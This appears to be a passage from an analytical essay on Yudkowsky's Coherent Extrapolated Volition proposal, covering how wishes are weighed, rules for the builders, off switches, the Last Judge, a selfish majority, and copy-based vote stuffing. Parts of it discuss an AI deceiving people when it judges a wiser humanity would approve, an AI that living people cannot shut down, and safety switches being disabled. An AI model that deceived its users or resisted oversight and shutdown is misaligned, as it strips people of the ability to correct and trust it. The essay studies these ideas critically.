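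After extrapolating people's wishes, the AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". If humanity has not yet chosen between several possible futures, the AI should keep the options open and wait for us to choose. It should also act only where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere", meaning where they support each other.

Finally, the AI should extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we would wish. It would check whether Fred wants a certain desire to count before working out what follows from his desires. Yudkowsky used the condition on interpretation to let the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

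Yudkowsky later shortened the list in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a reference website for which he wrote about AI. He imagined people who knew everything the AI knew, considered all the arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act to the extent that most living people would predictably want the same things under these conditions. The list no longer included growing up together.

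### Strength, numbers and vetoes

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are clear and predictable and nobody strongly opposes them. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or hold a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A "minor, muddled preference" of 60% of humanity might therefore be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10%.

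Yudkowsky gave no formula for combining wishes, so this example uses invented numbers and an invented rule. A town of 100 people has to decide whether to light its streets all night. Sixty would slightly like the lights on, though many of them would complain about the glare. Ten are keen astronomers who want a dark sky, and the other thirty don't care. For each group, the AI multiplies the number of people by the strength of their wish, from 0 to 10, and by its clarity, from 0 to 1.

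| Group | People | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 60 | 2 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Dark sky | 10 | 8 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Don't care | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The astronomers win by 72 to 30, although they would lose a vote by 60 to 10. But if the AI judged the sixty less muddled and gave them a clarity of 0.75, their weight would rise to 90 and the lights would stay on. Whoever sets the scales for strength and clarity can therefore decide a close case. Economists have long argued about whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's wishes, and Yudkowsky did not say how the AI would do it.

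The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity than to stop something. Yudkowsky called what the AI does in the service of coherent wishes "influence". If people want to rule out one narrow disaster, a little agreement may be enough. If they want to push humanity into one narrow kind of future, they need a great deal. He also wanted distance, muddle and spread to weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't do this". With more invented numbers, a wish that starts with a weight of 100 might fade as follows:

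| Distance | "Do this" | "Don't do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 50 | 90 |
| Long | 10 | 70 |

Suppose the AI needs a weight of 60 to carry out a wish but only 40 to heed a warning. It will then refuse a wish from people who have changed moderately, but still heed a warning from people who have changed so much that we could not follow their reasons.

In an example from Yudkowsky, our distant future selves have an 80% probability of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason for the AI to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

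If spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem alone rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

These rules are cautious, but they favour the status quo. Ten slaveholders with a settled philosophy might outweigh sixty neighbours who are vaguely uneasy about slavery, and an AI that blocks a good reform can do as much harm as one that imposes a bad one. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky has the AI extrapolate people's wishes before weighing them. He hoped that few people would still defend slavery after extrapolation, but if the slaveholders did not change their minds, these rules would protect them.

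Strong feelings can also come from people who want to do harm. On Arbital, Yudkowsky had cited Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain and can use most of their influence on what they care about most. A small group of vegans could protect animals this way if everyone else cared little. In 2023 he added a correction, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything if the delegates cannot agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for no hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator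 as a starting point for the bargaining.

### A procedure for choosing the next procedure

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the first procedure the programmers write for working out what humanity wants. He did not intend it as a permanent government. Once it worked well enough, it would determine what procedure people would rather have, or more generally what code they would want to run. They might choose a better way to extrapolate volitions, a legislature, a constitution, or no Friendly AI of any kind.

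The programmers therefore would not have to get everything right the first time. They could test and adjust the first version for years, and it would have to be good enough to find a better one. But they would need to start with some definition of wanting, because an AI needs one even to ask what humanity wants.

He also described a "Nice Place To Live", his idea of how people might live under CEV if they chose to keep it for a while. It would have a small number of background rules, more like laws of nature than legislation, and would not manage the details of anyone's life. People would be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time. Ageing is a background rule of the present world, and he wanted to end it. He kept these ideas out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, they would be hard to remove once built in, and a good initial dynamic should be able to arrive at them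 without being given them.

Within two days of writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused these two purposes. His rules about coherence and influence would make sense for a place to live, where people should compromise and nobody should be able to force sudden changes. In the initial dynamic, they might prevent people from ever agreeing on something better, because a rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to abolish if people must first compromise on how to abolish it. He thought a "sufficiently strong win" might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely. The old rules might still appear in it, but only if they did not block such improvements. He left both the rules and the correction in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

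The choice of the next procedure is the most important decision CEV would ever make, but after the correction, readers cannot tell from the paper how large a majority it would take or whether a determined 10% could still block it. Yudkowsky gave up some of the caution about changes that protects minorities in order to allow larger changes, which protect everyone from the programmers' mistakes.

Yudkowsky was firmer about why the AI should combine people's wishes rather than give each person an AI of their own. A collective procedure could still lead to everyone going their own way. If the programmers began with separate procedures, they would have to permanently fix the rules for how these affect each other, with no collective way to revise them. They would also have to decide what to do about infants, who at six months may have no wish to become adults. This argument will not persuade someone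 who thinks a majority may never coerce an individual, and Yudkowsky conceded that his design is wrong if that view is right.

In a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky added that the AI should ask what extrapolated humanity would decide, a broader question than what it would want. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's wants could alter people to want things that were easy to provide. He wanted the AI to treat all its decisions, including those about its own code, as approximations of the ones humanity would make.

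Yudkowsky expected CEV to do fairly little. He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave them to work out their own future. As they grew wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could simply vote.

### Whether people's volitions would agree

One reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting agreement is that much disagreement comes from things that extrapolation would remove. People disagree about simple facts, solve problems badly, or act on impulses that would be weaker if they were more like the people they wished to be. They may also have made decisions that they would not want the AI to count.

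The other reason goes back to his 2001 comparison with a laser. Israelis and Palestinians, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, may hate each other, but their hatreds have different targets and cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Hatreds cancel only if they are mutual and about equally strong, so a prejudice that most people share would still add up, as in the 2001 design.

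The AI could also rely on statistical estimates of what people would want. In Yudkowsky's example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some measure under a perfect extrapolation, without knowing what any particular person would say. He thought people's extrapolated volitions were most likely to coincide where the need was most obvious.

Yudkowsky did not expect people to agree about everything. In the 2004 paper he considered it "quite unlikely" that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. The word "coherent" in the name has misled some readers. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should act only on the parts of a volition that are coherent, not that a volition must be coherent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still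 disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

People's extrapolated wishes may also fail to cohere. In 2004, Yudkowsky accepted that humanity may not want anything in this sense, and said that the AI must not force an answer by quietly computing something else. The attempt should then fail visibly and do no harm. Before giving up, the AI might extrapolate somewhat further or try one other order for the steps. He allowed only a small search of this kind, because an AI that can freely adjust the definition of "want" will eventually find one that produces agreement.

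Yudkowsky's later answer was more confident. On Arbital he wrote that if an extrapolation finds no coherent wish even to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making AI, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition and should think again. This is reasonable for such a basic wish, but it makes the theory harder to test, since its supporters can blame the definition whenever people's wishes fail to agree. He saw part of this danger and warned that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

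In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, an early critic on the SL4 mailing list also supposed that minds which keep learning tend to end up in one of a few stable outlooks, and that the same person might end up in any of several, depending on the surroundings in which they learn. The AI could average over all plausible surroundings and pick the outlook that most people would reach most often. The critic was uncomfortable with this because the result would depend on which surroundings the AI considered plausible. Yudkowsky's principle of keeping options open partly answers this concern, but an AI that must choose its own successor can't keep every option open.

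### What later papers make of convergence

Recent writers have mostly not assumed that reflection would lead people to agree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that under ideal conditions, rational people who kept talking would eventually settle on a single ethics. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as an example of this assumption. They suggest that a theory of AI safety can do without the axiom, just as mathematicians can build a consistent geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines.

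They also think the axiom is probably false, because some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. In their view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together. They want each AI to follow the norms of the community it works in, and control over AIs to be spread among many centres.

Leibo and colleagues' evidence is relevant but not decisive. A few more years of education are a much smaller change than those CEV would have an AI imagine, and nobody can test such changes by experiment. The axiom they criticize is also stronger than Yudkowsky needed, since he doubted that there was a single moral theory and wanted the AI to act only where wishes agreed. Their criticism applies better to the authority he gave to extrapolated wishes. When a person's present wishes conflict with those of an imagined, wiser self, CEV often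 treats the present ones as a mistake, while Leibo and colleagues see a lasting difference that people have to live with.

Several of these ideas appeared a few months earlier in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which describes CEV as perhaps the most perfect form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal. In a story from Yudkowsky's paper, an atheist and the religious fundamentalists who are programming a superintelligence agree only on a procedure. The fundamentalists still expect it to show that everyone will come to share their faith, and Yudkowsky prefers not to disturb that belief. The 2024 paper wrongly describes the two sides as finding that they share a single volition.

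Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might affect the long-term future, examines Yudkowsky's reasons more directly in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The paper accepts that superintelligent advisers could settle many factual disputes and correct many errors of reasoning, but it still predicts that people will diverge. People now agree on things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a cure for a disease. If each had enough power to pursue their ideal, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider close to worthless.

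The paper compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people's present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after long reflection, because they have hardly started to reflect. If there are no moral facts independent of what people want, better reasoning cannot remove every difference either. Each person would still have to choose how much to trust their first intuitions, how to resolve contradictions, and how far to move from their present views through reflection. Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves these choices to each person, so people may choose differently.

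This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future, which was the authors' main question. It is a weaker argument against a CEV that only gives first aid, because people whose extrapolated wishes differ widely may all still want to stay alive. The authors also expect that groups with different ideals could trade. If most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority.

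Some mathematical results support the idea that reflection eases conflict even when it does not end disagreement. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that when people can refine their values with reasonable effort, they can expect to benefit, and that this can turn a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. Two people fighting over an orange may find, once they think about why they want it, that one wants the juice and the other the peel. The results about conflict assume common knowledge of the situation, and the gains may shrink without it. They also concern what people can expect before they reflect, so someone may still discover that they want the whole orange.

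Other papers from 2026 try to do without a single endpoint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of deciding what an AI should aim for from those of finding out what people want and keeping up as it changes. CEV is an answer to the first problem. It makes finding out what people want harder, since an AI would have to learn what they would want as well as what they do want. It handles change by letting the volition shift as people make new decisions.

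In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AIs to actively help people flourish without imposing one ideal of the good life. They think what makes a life good may vary with culture, personal development and circumstances, and they want people and communities to choose what their AIs aim at. Krier also worked on the 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues, which recommends the same four design principles, so the two papers are not independent arguments for designing around disagreement.

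*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares Yudkowsky's aim of looking past people's present choices but keeps only part of his method. It makes accurate beliefs, competence, honesty and predictable rules a minimum for every AI, because these help with almost any goal, and leaves the rest to people's differing values. Testers can check an AI's accuracy today, but nobody can check what humanity would want after thinking faster. The minimum also overrides extrapolated volition. An AI working under CEV would deceive people if it concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of some kindly deception, while an AI working under this proposal would not. But somebody has to write the minimum and decide that it outranks what people would want, and Yudkowsky did not think programmers had the right to make such decisions for humanity.

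## What coherent extrapolated volition forbids its builders to decide

The 2004 paper also works as a code of conduct for the people who would build the AI. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" whose job does not entitle them to a bigger vote than anyone else. He wanted them to act as they would want another team to act in their place. This is much like his symmetry test of 2002, but this time he spelled out what the builders must not do.

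Besides being fair, Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight. If the first programmers could shape the future to their own taste, every group with strong views would want to be first, or to stop whoever was ahead.

### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Critics asked what happens if someone called Dennis thinks it is fair for him to own the whole world. Dennis would call coherent extrapolated volition unfair, so it seems no procedure can be fair by everyone's standards.

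Yudkowsky answered by asking the critic whether a programmer should listen to Dennis. The critic may recommend any policy, but the programmer will delete the critic's own name from it before reading. A completely selfish critic would most like to get the world himself, but he can't ask for that. Giving it to Dennis is about the worst option left, while a policy of counting everybody at least includes the critic. So even a selfish critic should tell the programmer to ignore people like Dennis.

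Rawls had used a similar device, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Yudkowsky's advisers do know who they are, so they can favor themselves without naming anyone. A landowner could recommend weighting people's wishes by the land they own. The programmer would have to reject descriptions that favor particular people as a name would, and people will disagree about which descriptions do.

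The argument gives a programmer a reason to ignore Dennis, but it wouldn't change Dennis's mind. Yudkowsky remarked that he had only heard the objection made on Dennis's behalf, never by someone who wanted the world for himself, and that anyone with a concrete alternative would have to defend it too. It is reasonable to ask that of a critic, but it doesn't help if Dennis is the programmer or the programmer's employer.

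### What the al-Qaeda programmers would advise

People also asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. His first answer was that the terrorists would lose control of it, as almost anyone else would, and it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who were more likely to build an AI first and would do as much damage.

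He then made the case harder for himself. He imagined terrorists brilliant enough to solve the technical problems, who still wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. Since nobody careless could get that far, he also assumed that they were cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some error of their own. Their discussion goes roughly like this:

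1. One of them proposes a thought experiment. If an atheist American Jew were writing a superintelligence, what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam?
2. Another would tell him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. The others point out that he would never take this advice, and that he might misread the book if he did.
3. So they look for advice that would rescue someone from deep errors he doesn't know he is making. The best way to persuade him to accept it is to show him that he would want them to follow it too.

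Yudkowsky thought they would end up telling him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together with humanity. They would still fear that his mistakes went too deep, so they would want other people included in the extrapolation. He would refuse to include only Muslims, so they would settle for the whole world. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to a medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Neither side would know what to say about long distances, and both would leave that to their medium-distance selves.

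Yudkowsky applied the same exercise to himself by asking what he would tell terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin things, and then taking his own advice. He and the terrorists would therefore choose the same procedure while expecting opposite results.

This agreement is fragile. The terrorists accept the procedure partly because they believe it will prove them right, and if they learned that extrapolated humanity would be atheist, they would have a strong motive to interfere. Yudkowsky saw this, and wanted them to set up safeguards against finding out. He was also less sure of the agreement than the story suggests. He wrote that he did not know whether the projects would have anything to fight over, even leaving aside those run by Dennises and by people with no moral caution. He thought they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know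 either.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that real opponents would get even this far. It argues that communities differ in their epistemic norms, their standards for which kinds of argument to accept. Many refuse to base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals, because self-interest is easy to hide in them. The al-Qaeda story is such a chain, in which Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who imagine a Jewish programmer who considers what he would want the terrorists to do. Yudkowsky also gave his terrorists an education in evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory, so they already argued the way he did. A real fundamentalist might reply that God has settled the matter and that nobody should consult an unbeliever about it.

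If so, the story does not show that hostile groups would converge on CEV. It may still guide a single builder, who can follow its advice whether or not opponents would do the same.

### Off switches and repeated attempts

The code allows programmers to stop the AI but not to adjust it once it is running. In Yudkowsky's words: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He regarded tinkering with a running CEV as taking over the world, but he thought anyone may decline to do something or halt work already begun. The team could dissolve the AI, vote on whether to dissolve it, or let somebody else decide. Eventually the programmers would have to set the AI running for good, after which they would have no special role.

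Programmers could choose the result of CEV without ever altering it while it runs, by stopping the AI whenever they dislike what it is about to do, changing the procedure, and starting again until they get something they like. Yudkowsky therefore limited them to about three tries. If the ordinary version failed, they might extrapolate one idealised human, perhaps with a push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

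He measured the influence this gives them in bits. A choice between two options is one bit, and a choice among n options is log₂(n) bits. Three tries therefore give them about 1.6 bits, and sixteen would give them four. He thought a team that needed more than three tries was incompetent, even if it saved humanity.

An example shows how fast the influence grows. Suppose the programmers secretly want a result that any reasonable procedure has a one-in-eight chance of producing, and that the tries are independent.

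| Tries allowed | Influence in bits | Chance of getting the result they want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 88% |

Three tries nearly triple the programmers' chances, a large advantage for people who are supposed to have no more say than anyone else. The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake, since a one-bit choice can determine whether humanity survives. Nor does it account for how the programmers drew up their list. A team that privately considered a thousand procedures and then tried the three most promising has used its position far more than the figure of 1.6 bits suggests.

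### The Last Judge

If programmers may stop the AI, someone could first preview the future it plans to create. Yudkowsky was wary of this because people might use their present values to veto moral progress. He imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition if it led there. He was certain that something in any good future would horrify us too.

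Arbital describes the opposite risk. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, the lack of glorious deaths in battle would have appalled them. But if they had refused on principle to look and had made a technical mistake, the AI might have turned their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky suggested a possible compromise called the Last Judge, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the outcome and answer only 1 for go or 0 for stop. The programmers would learn nothing else, so they could not use the judge's reaction to adjust the result. In Arbital's example, the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Arbital adds that looking may be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that take control of the viewer's mind.

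In 2004 Yudkowsky had not decided whether the AI would need a Last Judge. He thought builders should generally trust nothing until they had seen it work better than they do, and he hoped a finished theory would tell them how to check. The judge might see a future in which the AI lets infants develop into something other than human adults, while their parents weep and wise philosophers explain why this is right. Yudkowsky doubted that he could judge ten cases like that correctly himself.

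*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on LessWrong, warns against relying on such a switch. It might fail, or people convinced they have found the correct goal might remove it. If it had blocked several launches and a rival team was close to finishing something much worse, even careful people could reasonably guess that the switch was faulty, disable it, and go ahead.

The essay mostly discusses a judge who has also been extrapolated, which adds another way to fail. If the programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, they may extrapolate something that isn't quite the person they chose. It might know that it isn't human, feel that it has no right to overrule humans, and approve everything. The judge in the 2004 paper could be an ordinary person, which avoids this problem but makes him less likely to understand what he is looking at. The essay compares the switch to a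 seat belt, which is worth having unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless.

### Choosing the wisest people

Samantha Atkins, whose questions Yudkowsky answered in the paper, suggested that a few rare individuals might have a better vision than everyone combined. He replied that CEV was already an attempt to find out what people would want if they were wiser. If the programmers instead wrote their own definition of wisdom and had the AI look for leaders who fitted it, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". They could count on getting the policies they liked, without writing any themselves, by defining a wise person as one who admires the right philosophers.

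He also did not want the AI to follow people who consider themselves wise. A majority of extrapolated humanity could decide to give the wise more weight, but he strongly disliked this idea because it came close to taking away other people's votes.

CEV has a standard of good judgement built in too, since it imagines people who know more and think faster. Yudkowsky's defence was that it has to start somewhere. The AI can't work out what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because it would already need a definition to do so. It can instead work out what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then use that definition in the next round. This avoids the circularity, but someone who believes that wisdom comes from prayer or a hard life could still object that the programmers have built in their own idea of wisdom.

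### The selfish 80%

In the paper's most disturbing case, the AI extrapolates people correctly, and 80% of them turn out to be selfish while 20% care about others. The selfish majority might pass a rule that people may do anything they like with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them, because the rule would not harm the majority. They might also take the vote away from the other 20% or make sure that they grow up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and refused to change the design to rule it out.

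Another questioner, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky argued against having the programmers add a bill of rights, because an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity did not believe in a right, programmers who built it in would be giving a minority's belief power over everyone else. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity to put a bill of rights into whatever replaced the initial dynamic, perhaps for all time. Until then, builders who feared a terrible outcome could appoint a Last Judge or refuse to launch.

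Yudkowsky's caution depends on people being able to add a missing right later. In the 80/20 case, the majority doesn't want to add it. The beings who most need the right can't ask for it, because they do not exist when the AI counts the votes. He presented the choice as between humanity and the programmers, but the programmers would also choose the rule that a majority may decide such things.

Yudkowsky later proposed on Arbital a way for builders to protect themselves. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition. It would then extrapolate the volition of only the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject everyone's result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would not care about anyone else. The extrapolated contributors would vote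 on that version too, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. In both votes, they would judge only whether the result was too horrible to allow, not whether rejecting it might get them something better.

Arbital argues that people whose selfish parts are left out have no grounds for complaint. If they think it is acceptable to act without regard for others, they can't object when the builders disregard them. Even so, this is a large retreat from the rule that programmers get no bigger vote than anyone else. The contributors get two vetoes, and weighting by contribution could give a rich sponsor the most say. But the contributors still can't write the result themselves, and can only end up with one of three outcomes. That amounts to about 1.6 bits of choice, which happens to be what Yudkowsky allowed in 2004.

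The 2026 paper *Position* puts honesty, lawfulness and other fixed limits above volition. It defends these limits by arguing that testers can check each one against something other than what people want. An honest statement, for example, must match what the AI believes.

These limits would not do much for the 20%. The paper defines the rule of law as predictable and impersonal application of rules, whatever a particular statute contains. A majority could therefore announce in advance that it would take away some people's votes, then apply that rule predictably. The AI would have to be honest with the minority about what was happening, but honesty would not restore their votes. To protect them, someone would have to specify substantive rights, which raises Yudkowsky's worry about getting three in ten wrong. *Position* recommends publishing the constraints in numbered versions that anyone affected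 can challenge, which is a sensible way to fix mistakes as long as people can still change the AI.

### From a collective procedure to an individual one

Rovner replied that the rights he had in mind would give a minority power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this amounts to giving each person a separate procedure, and that whoever builds it has chosen libertarianism for all of humanity. He wanted to start with a collective procedure only because it could later set everyone free. If individual procedures could become a collective one but not the reverse, he wrote, he would favour starting with individuals. He accepted that he might one day discover he was among the 5% whose philosophy leads to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity.

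But the majority has to agree to set people free. In the 80/20 case, once the selfish majority has taken away the others' votes, the minority is as stuck as it would be under a rule fixed by a programmer. People who start with separate procedures could still agree to pool them, though they couldn't force anyone who refused to join. The argument is therefore most convincing for rules that have to bind everyone, such as those on how people may treat the minds they create.

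Others looked for something in between. On the SL4 mailing list in November 2005, Russell Wallace asked for an escape clause that would let anyone leave the path the rest were following. He knew Yudkowsky feared letting people add conditions, but argued that even if a hundred would be bad, the right number need not be zero. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, agreed, but replied that in theory CEV would create the escape clause by itself if it was a good idea. In practice, he thought the result would depend on the starting conditions far more than Yudkowsky might like. He preferred to adjust the structure of the procedure so that it reached some conclusions more easily, rather than write rules directly, though under the 2004 code this would look a lot like steering.

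*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests a narrower protection. The AI would count a wish about Steve only if it showed concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The majority's ill will toward the 20% would then no longer count against them. But a sincere wish to save Steve from his own religion shows concern for his well-being, so it would count even if Steve hated it. The suggestion also protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, not the beings created for torture.

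### Hibbard on governments and rival projects

All these rules assume that the programmers remain in charge of their project. Hibbard attacked this assumption in December 2005, repeating his 2003 complaint that the Singularity Institute ignored politics. He read the 2004 paper as telling people not to bother with the politics of AI, which left the institute only the plan of building the AI before anyone else. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating competitors that included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

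Even if the institute got there first, Hibbard expected the US government to seize its work. It might first offer the institute's researchers a chance to cooperate, provided they could get security clearances. He now cited as a precedent the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or published his work.

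Hibbard also argued that if the AI safely shut down after finding that humanity's wishes did not cohere, nothing would stop another group from building a superintelligence by other means. He thought such a failure likely, because a prediction of what people would want yields a range of possible futures, and one volition may not fit them all. He added that the AI would need some values to guide its learning before it could work out humanity's wishes, and that the theory of CEV did not specify them. If he was right, the builders would have to choose those values as well.

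Under the off-switch rule, programmers could respond to a government takeover by dissolving the AI before officials reached it. But the officials could keep the researchers' notes and hire other people to finish the job. Hibbard's example, the government's attempt to suppress work on cryptography, is less bleak than he made it sound, because he mentions that the government later more or less gave up. That took years, and a team with a nearly finished superintelligence might not have that long.

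The other hope is that an official, like the al-Qaeda programmers, might accept CEV because it does not favour the other side. This works only if the official is not another Dennis. Nothing in Yudkowsky's code would stop a Dennis with an army, whereas regulation, which Hibbard preferred, is at least meant to. Hibbard was less fair in claiming that CEV computes a "final" volition for humanity, because Yudkowsky had designed the first procedure so that people could replace it.

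### Freedom under a machine that means well

Even a perfectly executed CEV might leave people unfree. The republican tradition of political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. A superintelligence that carried out humanity's wishes would be in the master's position, since people could not stop it if it turned against them. This would be true even if its builders had given up control, because nobody else would have gained it.

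Yudkowsky believed that under CEV humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god. If people screamed, the AI would change the rules, and if it could predict that they would scream later, it would change them now. He gave the AI no moral authority, so people would have no duty to defer to it in forming their opinions. As people grew wiser, their direct votes would replace it.

A republican would answer that the AI still decides whether people's objections count. People need to be able to enforce their objections, which ultimately requires the power to remove whoever rules them. Under the 2004 paper's proposal, the AI would replace itself or shut down if extrapolated humanity wanted that, but living people could not shut it down themselves. An engineer could try to make the AI permanently incapable of wanting to ignore us, but then any mistake about what we want would also be permanent.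 Someone who takes this objection seriously will probably conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that somebody would build one anyway, and that living under a humane superintelligence would be better than being dead.

### The power to choose the starting point

Yudkowsky admitted that his rules leave the programmers with a lot of power, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers have to write the first definition of volition, and different reasonable definitions might lead, after many rounds of rewriting, to different stable results.

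Yudkowsky gave two reasons not to worry too much about the programmers' influence on the outcome. First, accidents also have large effects. A bird singing outside the programmers' window might change the future as much as anything they did on purpose, and he himself had started thinking about volition after reading a science-fiction novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*. Second, he expected the programmers' choices to be technical ones that nobody could turn to their own advantage. Some random number fed into the program at the start might make you ruler of Australia, but you would not know which number to pick.

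This is convincing about random numbers, because nobody can exploit an effect that nobody can predict. The effects of other choices are easier to foresee. The al-Qaeda programmers wanted medium-distance extrapolation because they thought it would favour Islam. The 2004 paper starts from the billions of humans alive today and lets them decide whether to give chimpanzees a vote, which is plainly worse for the chimpanzees than counting them from the beginning. The builders can't leave this choice to humanity, because they must tell the AI whom to ask before it can ask anyone.

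## Disputes over who is counted and with what weight, 2010 to 2017

Yudkowsky wanted every living human to have an equal say in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In 2010 Wei Dai wrote a short story in which a man named Dr. Evil exploits this. The story is set in 2045, a week before the Singularity Institute will start its CEV. Dr. Evil has no time to build a rival superintelligence, but he can scan his brain and run the scan as a program, called an upload. If uploads count as human, every copy he makes should get a vote.

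He has room to store only a few hundred uploads, but he realises he can compress a trillion nearly identical files into little more space than one. The AI might treat identical copies as one person, so he gives each copy a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive.

### Votes for copies

If there are eight billion other people and every mind gets one vote, Dr. Evil's share depends on the number of copies:

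| Copies | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.000004% |
| 8 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 99.2% |

CEV considers how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. This makes the problem worse in the case of a trillion copies of a determined man, because they all want the same thing, strongly and clearly, and so their wishes cohere better than anyone else's.

Some readers of the story thought the plan would fail because each copy would want to rule the world himself, leaving Dr. Evil with a trillion rivals. That might stop a vain man, but not someone who wants everybody to follow his religion, because he wouldn't care which of his copies brought this about. The problem can also arise by accident. A scientist who has never heard of CEV might copy himself into a trillion branches, have each one test a different hypothesis, and then merge them. If CEV started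 before the merge, he would dominate it.

One suggested fix was to treat similar minds as a group, so that all the copies together get barely more than one vote. But ordinary people can be similar too. In a town where 90 people think alike and 10 eccentrics each think differently, the 90 would share about one vote and the eccentrics would have ten, giving a tenth of the town about 91% of the vote.

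Another fix was to weight each mind by its hours of unique experience. Suppose each of the trillion copies has had one minute of unique experience and the average person has had 30 years. The copies would have about 1.9 million years between them and eight billion people would have 240 billion, so the copies would get less than a thousandth of one percent of the total weight. To reach half, Dr. Evil would have to run every copy for about three months, which would take an enormous amount of computing. This limits the influence of someone with slow computers, but it still favors anyone who can afford fast ones. It also gives an eighty-year-old eight times the weight of a ten-year-old.

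The AI could instead count every human mind that might have existed. Dr. Evil's copies would then be a tiny minority among the possible versions of everyone else. The programmers would have to define "human" well enough to pick out human minds from all possible minds. If they counted every mind close to a typical one, they could get almost any result by changing which mind they treated as typical. If they took the average of all existing minds, Dr. Evil could shift the average by copying himself.

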